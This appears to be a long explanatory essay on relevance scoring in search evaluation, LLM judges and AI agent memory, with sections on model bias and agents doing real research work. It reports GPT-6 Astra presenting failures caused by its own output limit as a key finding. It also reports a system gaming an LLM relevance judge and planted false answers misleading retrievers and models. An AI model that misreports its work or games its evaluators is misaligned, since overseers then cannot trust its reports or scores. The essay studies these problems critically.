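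Each pair is weak evidence on its own, because the models' answers vary. The overall counts are stronger evidence, but the test for the word lists treated every word as independent, even when several came from summaries of the same record, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. For single words such as "unable" and "complex", Rickman also required a significant difference in a second test that accounted for which record each summary came from. More than 30 words passed both tests for Gemma, and none did for Llama 3. Results were similar for about 400 artificial case notes.

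Measures of tone were less reliable. Rickman rejected one tone classifier because it scored the original records differently when only the gender had changed. The other two both rated Gemma's summaries as more positive for women, but the correlation between their scores was only 0.09.

Gemma and Llama 3 are similar in size, came out in the same year and summarised the same records. A gender gap is therefore avoidable when a language model does this job, and a council can't assume that one model is safe because another passed a test. The study doesn't show what caused the difference, which could be the training data, the post-training or both. The results also may not apply to newer models from Google or Meta.

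Rickman argues that the wording could affect care, because English councils allocate services according to need. A manager who reads that a man has a complex medical history, and that a woman with identical needs lives in a town house, might send someone to the man first. This is plausible, but no social workers made decisions from the summaries in the study, so it didn't measure any effects on care. A visit to the person's home might also correct a misleading first impression.

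### Picking out the key findings in research

The models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones can do much longer and harder tasks. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye published *We tried to automate Epoch*, which reports how leading models performed on real work from Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI. The researchers graded the results by the criteria they would apply to an employee. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average.

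In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It set their output limit too low, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The figure was correct, and missing answers can be an important result. To recognise that they weren't important here, GPT-6 Astra needed to connect them to the limit it had set earlier.

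A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including newer versions from both companies. None met the standard for employees on any task, and the models still struggled to pick out the key findings in research tasks. All the tasks came from one organisation, whose staff also decided which findings were key, so other researchers might grade some answers differently. But GPT-6 Astra's choice in the October experiment would be hard to defend.

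Fable 5.1 also had trouble deciding what to include in graphic design. Hong and colleagues gave it many examples of Epoch's charts and asked for a new one in the same style. It produced a graph with far too much information, while a human designer given the same task drew a simple one. Yet Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, and Epoch had already dropped basic chart-making from the test and partly automated it.

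## How do search systems turn relevance into a number?

A search engine scores each document in a collection, which may hold millions, for relevance to the query and returns the ones with the highest scores. Researchers score the returned lists to compare search engines, usually with a method that is older than the web. Scoring documents and scoring lists both require a definition of relevance that a computer can apply.

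### Judges and pools

Researchers still test search engines with a method that Cyril Cleverdon developed in the 1960s, in indexing experiments at Cranfield in England. The experimenter fixes a collection of documents and a set of queries, and judges mark each document as relevant or not relevant to each query. A search engine does well if it ranks the relevant documents first. As Soboroff explains in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024), the method makes the simplifying assumption that relevance means being on the right topic. It also assumes that one document's relevance doesn't depend on any other's, so a second copy of a news story counts as much as the first, and that the judges' opinions can stand in for those of all users.

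Slides from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, list the objection that "topical similarity is not utility". The information scientist Tefko Saracevic similarly argued that relevance depends on the user's situation. A page about the symptoms of measles is on topic for both a medical student and the parent of a feverish child, but the parent needs to know whether to go to hospital tonight.

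Judges could read every document in the small early collections, but those of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which NIST has run since the early 1990s, are too large for that, so TREC uses pooling. Each team submits a ranked list for each query, the organisers combine the top results from all the lists, and the person who wrote the query judges only those. The judging typically takes six contractors two to four weeks. Any document outside the pool usually counts as not relevant, so a later system loses marks for finding a useful document that nobody judged. Similarly, unjudged pairs of questions earned no credit in a 2025 track on the trustworthiness of news, according to *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems that Help Readers* (2026).

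Judges often disagree about individual documents. NIST's *Cranfield Tradition* defends using their judgments on the grounds that different judges "almost always produce the same comparative results". Researchers check this with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and reversed ones −1. *Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (2023) compared rankings of systems under two sets of human judges. For one common score, τ was 0.83 on Chinese documents but 0.65 in another language, so the order of systems was fairly stable but did change with the judges.

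In 2001, Soboroff and two colleagues tested an extreme form of the idea by marking random documents from the pool as relevant. The best systems then looked as bad as the worst. A later paper explained that random marking rewards systems for finding what most other systems find, while the best systems had found documents that the others missed.

### The discount for position

TREC and many other evaluations score ranked lists with normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). Judges give each document a grade, and the formula divides the grade by a number that grows with the document's position in the list:

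DCG = Σ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1),

where gᵢ is the grade of the document in position i. The divisor is 1 for the first position, about 1.58 for the second and 2 for the third. Dividing the total by the DCG of the best possible list gives nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a collection has one document with grade 4, two with grade 3, and the rest with grade 0. Search engine A puts the grade 4 document first, followed by two with grade 0. Engine B puts a grade 0 document first, followed by the two with grade 3. The best possible list has a DCG of 4 + 3/1.58 + 3/2 = 7.39.

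| Engine | Grades in order | DCG | nDCG | Score with no discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 0, 0 | 4.00 | 0.54 | 4/10 = 0.40 |
| B | 0, 3, 3 | 3.39 | 0.46 | 6/10 = 0.60 |

The discount changes the winner from B to A, even though the grades stay the same. Using a logarithm is a judgement about how much each position matters. It suits a person who reads the first result and perhaps glances at the second. It suits retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) less well, because a program gives all the retrieved passages to a language model, which writes an answer from them. That model might do better with B's list. Evaluators also choose the numbers for the grades. Some replace each grade g with 2^g − 1, which turns 4 into 15 and 3 into 7. A would then win even without a discount, by 15 to 14.

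The evaluator must also decide how far down the list to look. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for 46 sets of search results. One set ranked third when nDCG covered the top 30 results and 19th when it covered the top 100.

The grades in this track measured breadth. Each query was a request of two or three sentences, which the organisers had divided into sub-topics. A request about the effects of sport on society, for example, had sub-topics such as athletes' pay and the influence of business. A passage that covered one sub-topic got grade 2, two or three got grade 3, and four or more got grade 4. Even an excellent passage could therefore get no more than 2 if it covered only athletes' pay. A program had written the requests by merging related search queries, so there was no single user whose situation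 the judges could consider.

### What embedding search rewards

Older search engines look for the words of the query. The best-known formula, BM25, scores a document higher for containing a rare query word than a common one. Many newer systems instead compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent text. A model calculates one for every passage in advance and one for each query when it arrives, and the system returns the passages that score highest on cosine similarity or a related measure. This can match "glasses" with "spectacles", which BM25 can't, but the model has to fit everything in a passage into a single embedding before any query arrives.

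Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, tested what raises a passage's score. They took encyclopedia articles in which a single sentence answered a question, then made pairs of documents that differed in one respect. For each comparison they used 250 questions. The embedding models gave higher scores when:

- the answer came at the start of the document and not further down;
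- the sentence with the answer stood alone, without the rest of the article;
- the document spelled a name exactly as the question did;
- other sentences repeated the name.

Most of the models also scored a document higher if it contained the answer, but this effect was often weaker than the others. One model, Contriever, was trained without examples of questions and relevant passages, and it tended to give a higher score to the document without the answer.

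Fayyaz and colleagues then combined the effects. For a question about who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, one document repeated the title twice and added that the game had received mixed reviews. The other named the publisher, Ubisoft, in the middle of several sentences about a town in Nigeria. Across 250 such pairs, the best of eight models chose the document with the answer 8.0% of the time, and the worst 0.4%.

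This last test is very harsh. Few people would look for a video game's publisher on a page about a Nigerian town, and real documents seldom put an answer in text on an unrelated subject. The tests that changed one feature are better evidence about ordinary searches, because a long article often has its answer as late as the ninth paragraph.

The combined test is closer to a realistic attack. Fayyaz and colleagues added a false answer to the repetitive document, and the embedding models ranked that document above the one with the true answer every time. GPT-4o answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when given the document with the true answer. With the false document, the language models did worse than with no document.

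### Documents that cannot come up together

Some failures of embedding search come from geometry, and better training can't remove them. Suppose each embedding has two numbers and a length of 1, so every document is a point on a circle. Four documents lie around the circle in the order A, B, C, D. A query is another point on the circle, and the search returns the two nearest documents. These are always neighbours, so no query can return A and C together, or B and D. Moving the documents around only changes which two of the six pairs are impossible.

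More numbers allow more combinations. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a lower limit on how many are necessary. Suppose there are n documents, each embedding has d numbers, and every possible set of k documents must be the top result for some query. Suppose also that the wanted documents must outscore the others by at least 2γ. Then

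C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d,

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents. The reason is that each set needs its own query, these queries must lie a minimum distance apart, and only so many fit into the available space.

With γ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 11^d. A hundred documents form 4,950 pairs, which is more than 11³ (1,331) but less than 11⁴ (14,641), so each embedding needs at least four numbers. In practice, when Weller and colleagues had a computer adjust the embeddings directly, with no language involved, it needed more than 18. For a million documents and sets of 1,000, the theoretical minimum is 3,296 numbers, whereas most web-scale search uses fewer than 1,000. The theorem therefore proves that some searches must fail, but not that people make those searches. Hardly anyone will ever want most of those sets, and for sets of ten the minimum is only 52.

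The researchers therefore built a simple test called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things an invented person likes, and 1,000 queries such as "Who likes apples?" Two documents answer each query. The embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the right documents into their top 100 results, while BM25 scored almost perfectly. In a version with only 46 documents, the best embedding model put fewer than 60% of the right ones in its top two. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read all 46 documents and 1,000 queries at once, made no mistakes.

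The theorem doesn't explain the failures on the small version. Weller and colleagues found that 12 numbers per embedding were enough for it, and the models they tested had between 1,024 and 4,096. The way these models learn must be part of the cause, though extra training on similar examples hardly helped. Word matching isn't a full solution either, because BM25's score fell by more than 89% when the researchers replaced the items in the documents with synonyms. Many search systems use a fast method to find candidates, then rank them with a slower model that reads the query and each candidate together. The slower model can correct a bad order but can't recover a document that the first step missed.

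### Which facts are vital?

When a system writes an answer instead of returning a list, evaluators need to decide what a good answer contains. *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Voorhees, 2003) describes a trial at NIST with 25 questions. For each question, an assessor listed the relevant facts and marked those that a good answer must include as "vital". For "Who is Christopher Reeve?", the assessor listed six facts and marked three as vital: his work as an actor, his accident and his treatment. The assessor did not mark his activism on spinal cord injury as vital, though a reader with such an injury might have cared about it most.

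An answer earned credit only for vital facts. One that mentioned Reeve's acting, accident and activism scored 2/3. Answers also lost marks if they used more than 100 characters per listed fact. The final score treated completeness as five times as important as brevity, a figure Voorhees calls "arbitrary". With less weight on completeness, a system that gave short answers rose from fourth place to first, and a wordy one fell from sixth to last of eight.

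Two assessors made separate lists and marked all the answers. Their rankings of the eight systems differed only in the order of two with nearly equal scores. Voorhees concluded that people broadly agree on what a definition should include. But the assessors could have produced similar rankings while disagreeing about many particular facts, and the paper doesn't report how often they gave the same fact the same label. In *Will pyramids built of nuggets topple over?* (2006), Lin and Demner-Fushman questioned how the scheme treats importance. According to *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025), they showed how to combine labels from several assessors into a graded score.

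TREC now uses the same scheme for RAG, and calls a fact that is useful but not essential "okay". Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, describe how GPT-4o can list the facts, label them and check answers against them. The main score is the number of vital facts that an answer fully supports, divided by the number of vital facts on the list. One question was how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade, in which European merchants took enslaved Africans to the Americas. The paper prints five facts from GPT-4o's list and five from a list that a NIST assessor had edited, with the marks for one answer. If those were the complete lists, the answer would score as follows:

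| List and marker | Vital facts only | All facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's list, marked by GPT-4o | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Edited list, marked by the assessor | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/5 = 0.20 |

The answer looks perfect or poor depending on who made the list and whether "okay" facts count. GPT-4o labelled as vital the wars that rulers fought to capture people, while the assessor labelled the sale of war captives as okay. Across the 20 questions for which assessors wrote their own lists, GPT-4o labelled 70% of the facts on its lists as vital, compared with 59% on the assessors' lists. The lists contained different facts, so this gap isn't a rate of disagreement.

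Rankings also depend on the score used and on whether a person or a model marks the answers. In the 2025 track, assessors marked answers from 20 systems by hand. One system ranked third on vital facts but ninth on the share of sub-topics covered. When GPT-4.1 marked the answers against the same facts, the top two systems on vital facts swapped places.

### Language models as judges

Human assessment is slow. In the 2024 track, assessors took about two and a half hours per question to write a list of facts, and about an hour to edit a draft from GPT-4o. Many researchers therefore want to replace human assessors with language models, both for marking answers and for the older task of judging whether a document is relevant.

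The best argument for using language models to judge relevance is that their judgements rank search systems in much the same order as people's do. Clarke and Dietz describe one such result in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (2024). Upadhyay and other researchers compared human judgements from the 2024 track with those of UMBRELA, a tool that asks a language model to grade passages. They found a τ of 0.89 and concluded that the tool "can replace fully manual judgments" for ranking systems. That is higher than the agreement between two sets of human judges in the 2022 track, though the tasks and systems were different. Pradeep and colleagues also found a τ of 0.89 between automatic and human marking of vital facts when assessors had edited a draft list, and 0.73 when they had written their own.

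Agreement on single items is much lower. In Pradeep and colleagues' study, the average τ for individual questions was between 0.36 and 0.54. In the 2025 track, the best automatic judges agreed with the human grades on the 0-to-4 scale only 30% to 34% of the time. Agreement is higher for simpler judgements. *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026) had OpenAI's o3 judge whether search results matched a picture. Its agreement with individual annotators was 0.57 to 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.64 to 0.68 between annotators. A judge can be wrong about many documents and still rank systems well, because errors that affect all systems equally cancel out in the averages.

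Clarke and Dietz object that errors need not affect all systems equally. The overall τ was high partly because some systems were so bad that any judge could spot them. Among the top 20 systems it was only 0.51, so the two rankings disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs. These top systems are the ones researchers need to compare when they claim an advance. The evidence is limited, however, because people had judged only 27 queries. The best systems may also be so close that two human judges would disagree about their order, but Clarke and Dietz don't report that comparison.

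They have stronger evidence that developers can exploit an automatic judge. A team from Clarke's university entered a system that used GPT-4o's relevance judgements to rank its results. The system ranked 5th under UMBRELA's judgements and 28th under human judgements.

In a simulation, Clarke and Dietz re-sorted every system's results by UMBRELA's grades and then scored them with the same grades. Twelve systems then had an nDCG above 0.95, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 under human judgements. Among the top five, τ was −0.40, so the UMBRELA and human rankings disagreed on seven of the ten pairs. This is the worst case, because the simulation used the same grades to sort and to score. But the re-sorting also improved the systems according to human judges, so honest developers have a good reason to build such a model into their products. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*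 (2023) had already warned of this circularity.

Soboroff, of NIST, argues that any fixed set of correct answers has this problem. Whoever supplies the answers gets a perfect score by definition, so a system that makes better decisions scores lower. Soboroff accepts that this is also true when people supply the answers. It matters more with a language model because the systems being tested often contain the same model or a newer one. If an old model's judgements are the standard, a better model will lose marks wherever it corrects them.

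A judge can also share the weaknesses of the systems it grades. Soboroff cites a study in which language models wrongly accepted passages that contained words from the query, which resembles the preference for literal matches that Fayyaz and colleagues found in embedding search. If a search engine and its judge both make this mistake, the score will rise and the problem will go unnoticed until a person reads the results. Soboroff would still let a model judge if it had learned from human judgements on the same queries, which the systems under test had not seen. He also suggests using models to look for mistakes in human assessors' work.

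## How do AI agents score which memories are relevant and important?

An agent that runs for days collects more notes than its language model can usefully read at once, so a program selects a few before each step. This is a kind of search, but the agent often writes the query itself, and the program may have to judge a note's importance long before there is any query. The best-known method comes from *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), which simulated a town of 25 characters controlled by a version of ChatGPT. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko, 2026), most agent memories that rely on retrieval still use the scoring scheme from *Generative Agents*.

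### Three numbers for every memory

Park and colleagues wrote a one-paragraph description of each character, and a program split it into separate memories. For example, one memory for John Lin, who runs a pharmacy, was that he loves his family. As the simulation ran, the program added an entry in plain English for each thing a character did or noticed nearby, such as an empty refrigerator or a conversation about a Valentine's Day party.

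Summarising the whole record worked badly. The researchers asked Isabella, who works in the café, what she was passionate about. A summary of all her memories led to a vague answer about collaboration and keeping the café clean. When the model was given a few selected memories instead, the answer was about making people feel welcome and planning the party.

The program selects memories by calculating three numbers for each one. One of them, recency, is 0.995ʰ, where h is the number of in-game hours since the program last retrieved the memory. Recency falls to 0.89 after a day and to 0.5 after nearly six days. Retrieving a memory resets h to zero, so memories that are retrieved often keep a high recency score.

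The language model rates each memory's importance from 1 to 10 once, when the program stores the memory. The prompt is an instruction to rate the memory's "likely poignancy", where 1 is "purely mundane", such as brushing teeth, and 10 is "extremely poignant", such as a break-up or a college acceptance. The model rated cleaning a room 2 and asking a crush out on a date 8.

Relevance is the cosine similarity between the embedding of the memory and the embedding of the current situation.

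The program then scales each measure so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

scaled value = (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

Finally, it adds the three scaled values. The formula allows a different weight for each, but Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1. The highest-scoring memories go into the model's prompt, as many as will fit.

### The insulin and the quarrel

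Suppose a company uses this scheme in a personal assistant. A user with diabetes asks what to pack for a weekend away, and the assistant has three memories. The user took insulin 48 hours ago (importance 2, similarity to the question 0.60), quarrelled with a sister 2 hours ago (8 and 0.35), and ran an errand 100 hours ago (5 and 0.20). The program has retrieved none of them since. Their recencies are 0.79, 0.99 and 0.61, and after scaling the scores are:

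| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.47 |
| Quarrel | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 2.38 |
| Errand | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

If the prompt has room for only one memory, it will include the quarrel and leave out the insulin. The insulin's rating of 2 is consistent with the rating instructions, which cover how poignant a memory is but not what would happen if the person forgot it. For someone who injects insulin every day, it is about as poignant as brushing teeth. If the model had rated the insulin 9, it would have ranked first, with a score of 2.47 against 2.13 for the quarrel. If the model had rated the insulin 7, the quarrel would still have ranked first, by 2.38 to 2.14.

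Adding an irrelevant memory can also change the order of two others. Suppose the insulin stays at 7 and the agent also has a memory of brushing teeth 1,000 hours ago, with importance 1 and similarity 0.20. The new memory scores 0 on everything, but it widens the scales for recency and importance, which raises the insulin's total to 2.65 and puts it ahead of the quarrel. This should happen less often in a store with thousands of entries, where a single addition rarely changes the highest or lowest value.

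### When a character reflects

The program also uses the importance ratings to trigger what Park and colleagues call a reflection. One starts when the ratings of a character's recent experiences add up to more than 150, which takes about 75 events rated 2 or 19 events rated 8. In practice, each character reflected two or three times a day.

1. The program gives the language model the character's 100 most recent memories and asks for the three most salient questions they could answer.
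2. It uses each question as a query and retrieves memories with the same three-part score.
3. The model draws five conclusions and lists the memories that support each one.
4. The program stores the conclusions as new memories, which later reflections can use in turn.

Park and colleagues introduced reflection because agents made shallow choices when they relied on raw memories alone. A student agent called Klaus, when asked to pick someone to spend an hour with, chose Wolfgang, the dormitory neighbour he met most often but hardly knew. With reflections available, he chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

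### Whose idea of importance?

Haghighi and colleagues distinguish what a system values from what it can represent at all, and they chose this program for the second of their two exercises. They ask whether the language model, the designers or the user should determine which events matter. In this program the model determines it, so assumptions from the model's training affect every program built on it, such as the default assumption that a break-up is important and breakfast is not.

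Haghighi and colleagues, who also read the released code, add that a character's description can change these defaults. But the prompt that Park and colleagues print contains only the scale and the memory, so breakfast would get the same rating for a chef testing a recipe as for anyone else. The released code may differ from the printed prompt. Either way, Haghighi and colleagues' main point holds, and the designers also influenced the ratings when they chose the examples. College acceptance, their example of a 10, fits an American teenager but not a retired fisherman. Neither paper tested how much the ratings would change with other examples or for other kinds of people.

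Another objection is that the program rates only events from the characters' waking hours, although many cultures treat dreams and visions as important experiences. Better ratings would not fix this, because the program doesn't record dreams at all. A developer could easily add them, since memories are sentences in plain English. The model could write a dream each night, and the program could store it like any other event. The rating prompt would then determine whether the dream later influenced the character.

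Haghighi and colleagues also argue that the characters' identities are fixed, but the program regularly writes a new summary of each character from retrieved memories. The summary includes the character's current occupation and feelings about recent progress, and only the name, age and personality traits carry over unchanged. Haghighi and colleagues are right that if a user set Isabella's stove on fire and this changed her life, the program would not rewrite her original description, but it also relies on the updated summary.

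Isabella did change. Other characters suggested ideas for her party, such as a Shakespeare reading, and she rarely refused. She later told an interviewer that she was very interested in literature. Park and colleagues list this among the program's errors and suspect that post-training had made the model too agreeable. They may be right about the cause, but people also pick up interests from their friends. Treating the change as a fault gives some support to the complaint that the researchers expected fixed identities.

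The last objection is that each character has a private memory, while people also remember together, through places, ceremonies and earlier generations. Information did spread between characters in the simulation. Only Isabella knew about the party at the start, and two days later 13 of the 25 characters knew. Five of the 12 she had invited, directly or through others, came. But each character stored its own copy of the news, and the town had no common record that could outlast its members. Neither study included a shared memory, so it is an open question whether one would make the characters more convincing.

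### What the raters compared

Park and colleagues tested the program by interviewing the characters after two simulated days, asking 25 questions such as who was running for mayor and what the character would do if breakfast were burning. One hundred people in the United States, 73 of them men, each watched a replay of one character's life and could read its memories. For each of five questions, these participants ranked five answers from most to least believable.

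The researchers turned the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system for ranking video-game players. Two sources with equal ratings should each win about half of their comparisons.

| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full program | 29.89 |
| Program without reflections | 26.88 |
| Program without reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers playing the character | 22.95 |
| Program without memories, reflections or plans | 21.21 |

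All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the program with no memory.

Haghighi and colleagues ask what it means for a human to be "a less believable human than a simulated agent". It probably means less than it seems to, because the crowdworkers weren't answering as themselves. Each watched a replay of one of the program's characters, looked through its memories and wrote answers in its voice. Park and colleagues included the workers as a check on basic competence, said that they didn't represent the best that people could do, and replaced the answers of four whose writing was incoherent or out of character. The program therefore beat hired workers at imitating its own characters. Haghighi and colleagues suggest that the workers may have done badly because they had to act within the limits of a simulated agent.

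They also argue that the test leaves no room for mistakes, even though people forget things. The ranking does little to support this, because the raters judged whether answers were believable, not whether they were correct, and the full program won despite its lapses. For example, Rajiv had heard about the election but said he hadn't been following it closely, and Tom remembered what he planned to discuss at Isabella's party but wasn't sure there was a party. The argument applies better to the researchers' own list of failures, where they count Rajiv's answer as an error, though many real neighbours would say the same.

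Park and colleagues removed whole types of memory in their test, but they never removed recency, importance or relevance from the scoring formula or changed the weights. Their results show that a character with memories is more believable than one without, but not that poignancy ratings help to find the right memories or that adding the three measures works better than using similarity alone.

### Choosing what to forget

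The program in *Generative Agents* keeps every memory, so it can choose among them after a query arrives. An assistant with limited storage has to delete some memories before then, much as the rules for compressing a model's KV cache delete words before anyone asks about them.

In *Learning What to Remember*, Chen and Cheng (2026) measured how much harder this makes the choice. They used 479 cases from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories. Each case has a question, about 500 messages, and labels marking the messages that contain evidence for the answer. A program scored the messages in each case and kept the top 30%. Chen and Cheng then counted how many of the labelled messages it had kept.

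| What the program scored | Evidence kept |
|---|---|
| Similarity to the future question | 97.9% |
| Four measures with learned weights | 77.0% |
| The same four measures with equal weights | 65.7% |
| Similarity to the user's messages in general | 51.8% |
| Reliability | 49.7% |
| Recency | 36.8% |
| Random choice | 30.0% |
| Similarity to the topic of the chat session | 28.6% |
| Emotional intensity | 20.1% |

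The first row is unrealistic because it gives the program a question that nobody has asked yet. Without the question, the program can only compare a message with the topic of its session, and similarity does no better than chance. For example, a user who mentions a nut allergy while planning a holiday will probably need the assistant to remember it in a conversation about dinner. Chen and Cheng conclude that tests of forgetting must hide the question from the program, because otherwise they measure retrieval.

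A program learned the weights by trial and error, changing them slightly at random and keeping each change that saved more of the evidence. Chen and Cheng used half of the cases for learning and the other half for testing, and repeated this with 20 different splits. A small neural network did no better than the weighted sum.

On average, the weights were 0.64 for reliability, 0.55 for emotional intensity, 0.23 for similarity to the user's messages and 0 for similarity to the session's topic. The reliability score comes from a simple rule that rates what the user wrote above what the assistant wrote. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning that the evidence in this benchmark tends to be in the user's messages. An assistant with the same weights might delete a restaurant recommendation it had made, even if the user later needed the name. Chen and Cheng accept that other kinds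 of work may need different weights.

Emotional intensity did worse than chance on its own but got the second-highest weight. This may be because emotional wording is common in the assistant's replies, which seldom contain the evidence, but helps to pick out the important messages among those from the user. The poor result on its own is a reason for caution about any scheme that equates importance with poignancy, but it doesn't test such a scheme directly, because Chen and Cheng measured emotion with a simple text-analysis program and not with a language model's ratings.

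The study measured what survived deletion, not whether an assistant then gave better answers. A model can fail to find a message that the program has kept, or find it and misuse it. Sheverev and colleagues cite some systems that scored almost perfectly when recalling facts from conversations but fell to between 40% and 60% when they had to use the same facts in a task such as navigating websites. Chen and Cheng also left three planned measures at zero, including how useful a memory is for the agent's tasks, because their simple set-up couldn't calculate them.

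### Importance as a list of percentages

Other designers write down what they mean by importance. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SF-AMS*, describe a memory system whose prompt gives the language model five criteria and a weight for each:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Stability (whether the information will stay true) | 30% |
| Relevance to the user's core identity | 25% |
| Frequency of use | 20% |
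| Timeliness | 15% |
| Emotional intensity | 10% |

This definition is much fuller than the simulated town's scale from brushing teeth to a break-up, which measured only emotion. It gives emotion a weight of 10%. But the percentages are only instructions to the model, which returns a single number between 0 and 1 with no explanation, so nobody can check whether stability made up 30% of it.

The prompt also sets a range of 0.85 to 0.95 for core identity and long-term preferences, and 0.20 to 0.40 for "time-sensitive temporary information". By these rules, the fact that a user has diabetes should score very high, while the fact that they took tonight's insulin at 7 p.m. should score low. But an assistant that forgets the insulin might remind the user to take a second dose, which could be dangerous.

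The system combines the model's number with fixed bonuses for particular types of entity in the text, then scales the result from 0 to 1. The resulting importance, I, affects how long a memory survives. Each memory has a survival score Φ, which the system updates at every step:

new Φ = max(0, Φ + I × u × d − λ).

Here u is 1 if the agent has just used the memory and 0 if it hasn't, d is lower for memories that closely resemble others, and λ is a fixed loss. When the store reaches its limit of 300 memories, the system deletes the one with the lowest Φ to make room for a new one.

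Suppose λ is 0.1 and d is 1, and the agent uses each of two memories once every five steps. The first has an importance of 0.9, so over five steps it gains 0.9 and loses 0.5. The second has an importance of 0.3, so it gains 0.3 and loses 0.5. The second will eventually fall to zero and may be deleted, even though the agent uses both equally often. If the model's importance rating was wrong, regular use may not be enough to make up for the error.

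The system sorts memories into classes by importance and also uses importance to decide which ones to keep. In tests, it forgot none of the memories in its top class, "core", and 65% of those in its lowest, "irrelevant". Yang and colleagues present this as a sign that the system keeps what is valuable, but it shows only that the mechanism works as designed.

The benchmark results are better evidence. On a version of LongMemEval, the system answered 68.5% of questions correctly, compared with 65.2% for the best rival, 60.8% for plain retrieval and 54.8% for a model that received the full text. Yang and colleagues also removed parts of the system and tested it on LoCoMo, another benchmark of long conversations. On open-domain questions, the full system scored 32.8 out of 100 for how well its answers matched the correct ones. Without the language model's ratings, it scored 10.6, lower than the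 13.7 the model scored with no memory system. Either badly chosen memories misled the model, or removing the ratings disrupted other parts that depended on them. Because the test removed the ratings altogether, it can't show whether 30% is a better weight for stability than 10%.

### Letting results decide

A rating made when a memory is stored is a prediction that the memory will be useful, and most systems never check it. Simsek (2026), in *When to Forget*, proposes keeping two running totals for each memory, one for successful tasks in which the agent retrieved it and one for failures:

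Memory Worth = successes / (successes + failures).

In the simplest version, all the memories retrieved for a task get equal credit for its success or blame for its failure. A new memory starts with a worth of 0.5. If an assistant retrieves the note about insulin for ten tasks of this kind and eight succeed, the note's worth becomes 0.8, regardless of its poignancy. The totals also show how much evidence there is. A memory with 80 successes and 20 failures has the same worth as one with eight and two, but there is much more reason to trust it.

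Simsek tested the idea in a simulation with 100 memories, each with a hidden usefulness between 0 and 1. In each of 10,000 rounds, a program drew eight memories at random, and the chance of success was their average usefulness plus some noise. At the end, the correlation between the ranking by Memory Worth and the ranking by hidden usefulness was 0.89. A comparison system that never updated its scores had a correlation of 0, but this was guaranteed because every memory kept the same score of 0.5.

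Simsek calls this the best case, because real agents don't retrieve memories at random. If an agent uses its most valuable memories for its hardest tasks, those memories are involved in the most failures. When Simsek simulated this, the correlation fell to about −0.33, so the more useful memories tended to rank lower. Counting only the hard tasks raised it to only 0.14. A note about insulin could rank too low for the same reason if the assistant retrieved it mainly for difficult medical questions.

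A useless memory can also gain credit because the agent usually retrieves it together with a useful one, as happened in a smaller test with real text and embedding search. More encouragingly, outdated memories in the same test fell to a worth of 0.17, while specialised but useful ones stayed at 0.77. Simsek says the score measures association, not cause, and recommends human review or further checks before an agent deletes a memory because of it. The method also needs somebody to define success, which is easier for a program that must pass a test than for a conversation about a quarrel.

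### Do the scores beat simpler rules?

Comparisons between memory systems can be misleading if one system gives the model much more text than another. Sheverev and colleagues tested eight systems on questions about research papers. At first Graphiti clearly scored highest, but it returned up to 2.6 million characters per question. When they limited every system to about 30,000 characters, Graphiti's structured memory scored 5.27 out of 10, while a plain search of the papers scored 7.25. Their own, more elaborate system scored 7.19. They estimate that the language model grading the answers can't reliably distinguish systems less than about a point apart, so the last two were effectively tied.

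On a second set of papers, adding BM25, an old word-matching formula, to embedding search produced the largest improvement. Those papers were full of distinctive names of models and software, which exact matching finds easily. At least for this kind of text, a better measure of relevance helped more than a new way of organising the memories.

*Measure Before You Manage* (2026) tests the scoring scheme from the simulated town on agents that fix software bugs. The researchers weighted relevance at 3, importance at 2 and recency at 0.5. They also redefined importance by having the language model rate, from 1 to 10, how relevant an item would be to later work on the task instead of how poignant it was. This change is sensible because poignancy rarely applies to error messages, but it makes importance a prediction of later relevance.

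They compared this version with four other ways of keeping the agent's working notes within a limit, including dropping the oldest items first. The main measure was how often the agent repeated an identical action, which may mean it had forgotten the result. Only eight of the 24 tasks ran to completion under every method. On those eight, the scoring scheme led to 0.4 fewer repeated actions per task than dropping the oldest items, a difference well within the range of chance. Its differences from the other three methods were not statistically significant either.

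The scheme needed 285 extra requests to the language model to rate importance, more than the 198 requests the agent made to do its tasks. Each task took 67 seconds longer on average than with the simple rule, though part of that may be because the agent took different steps.

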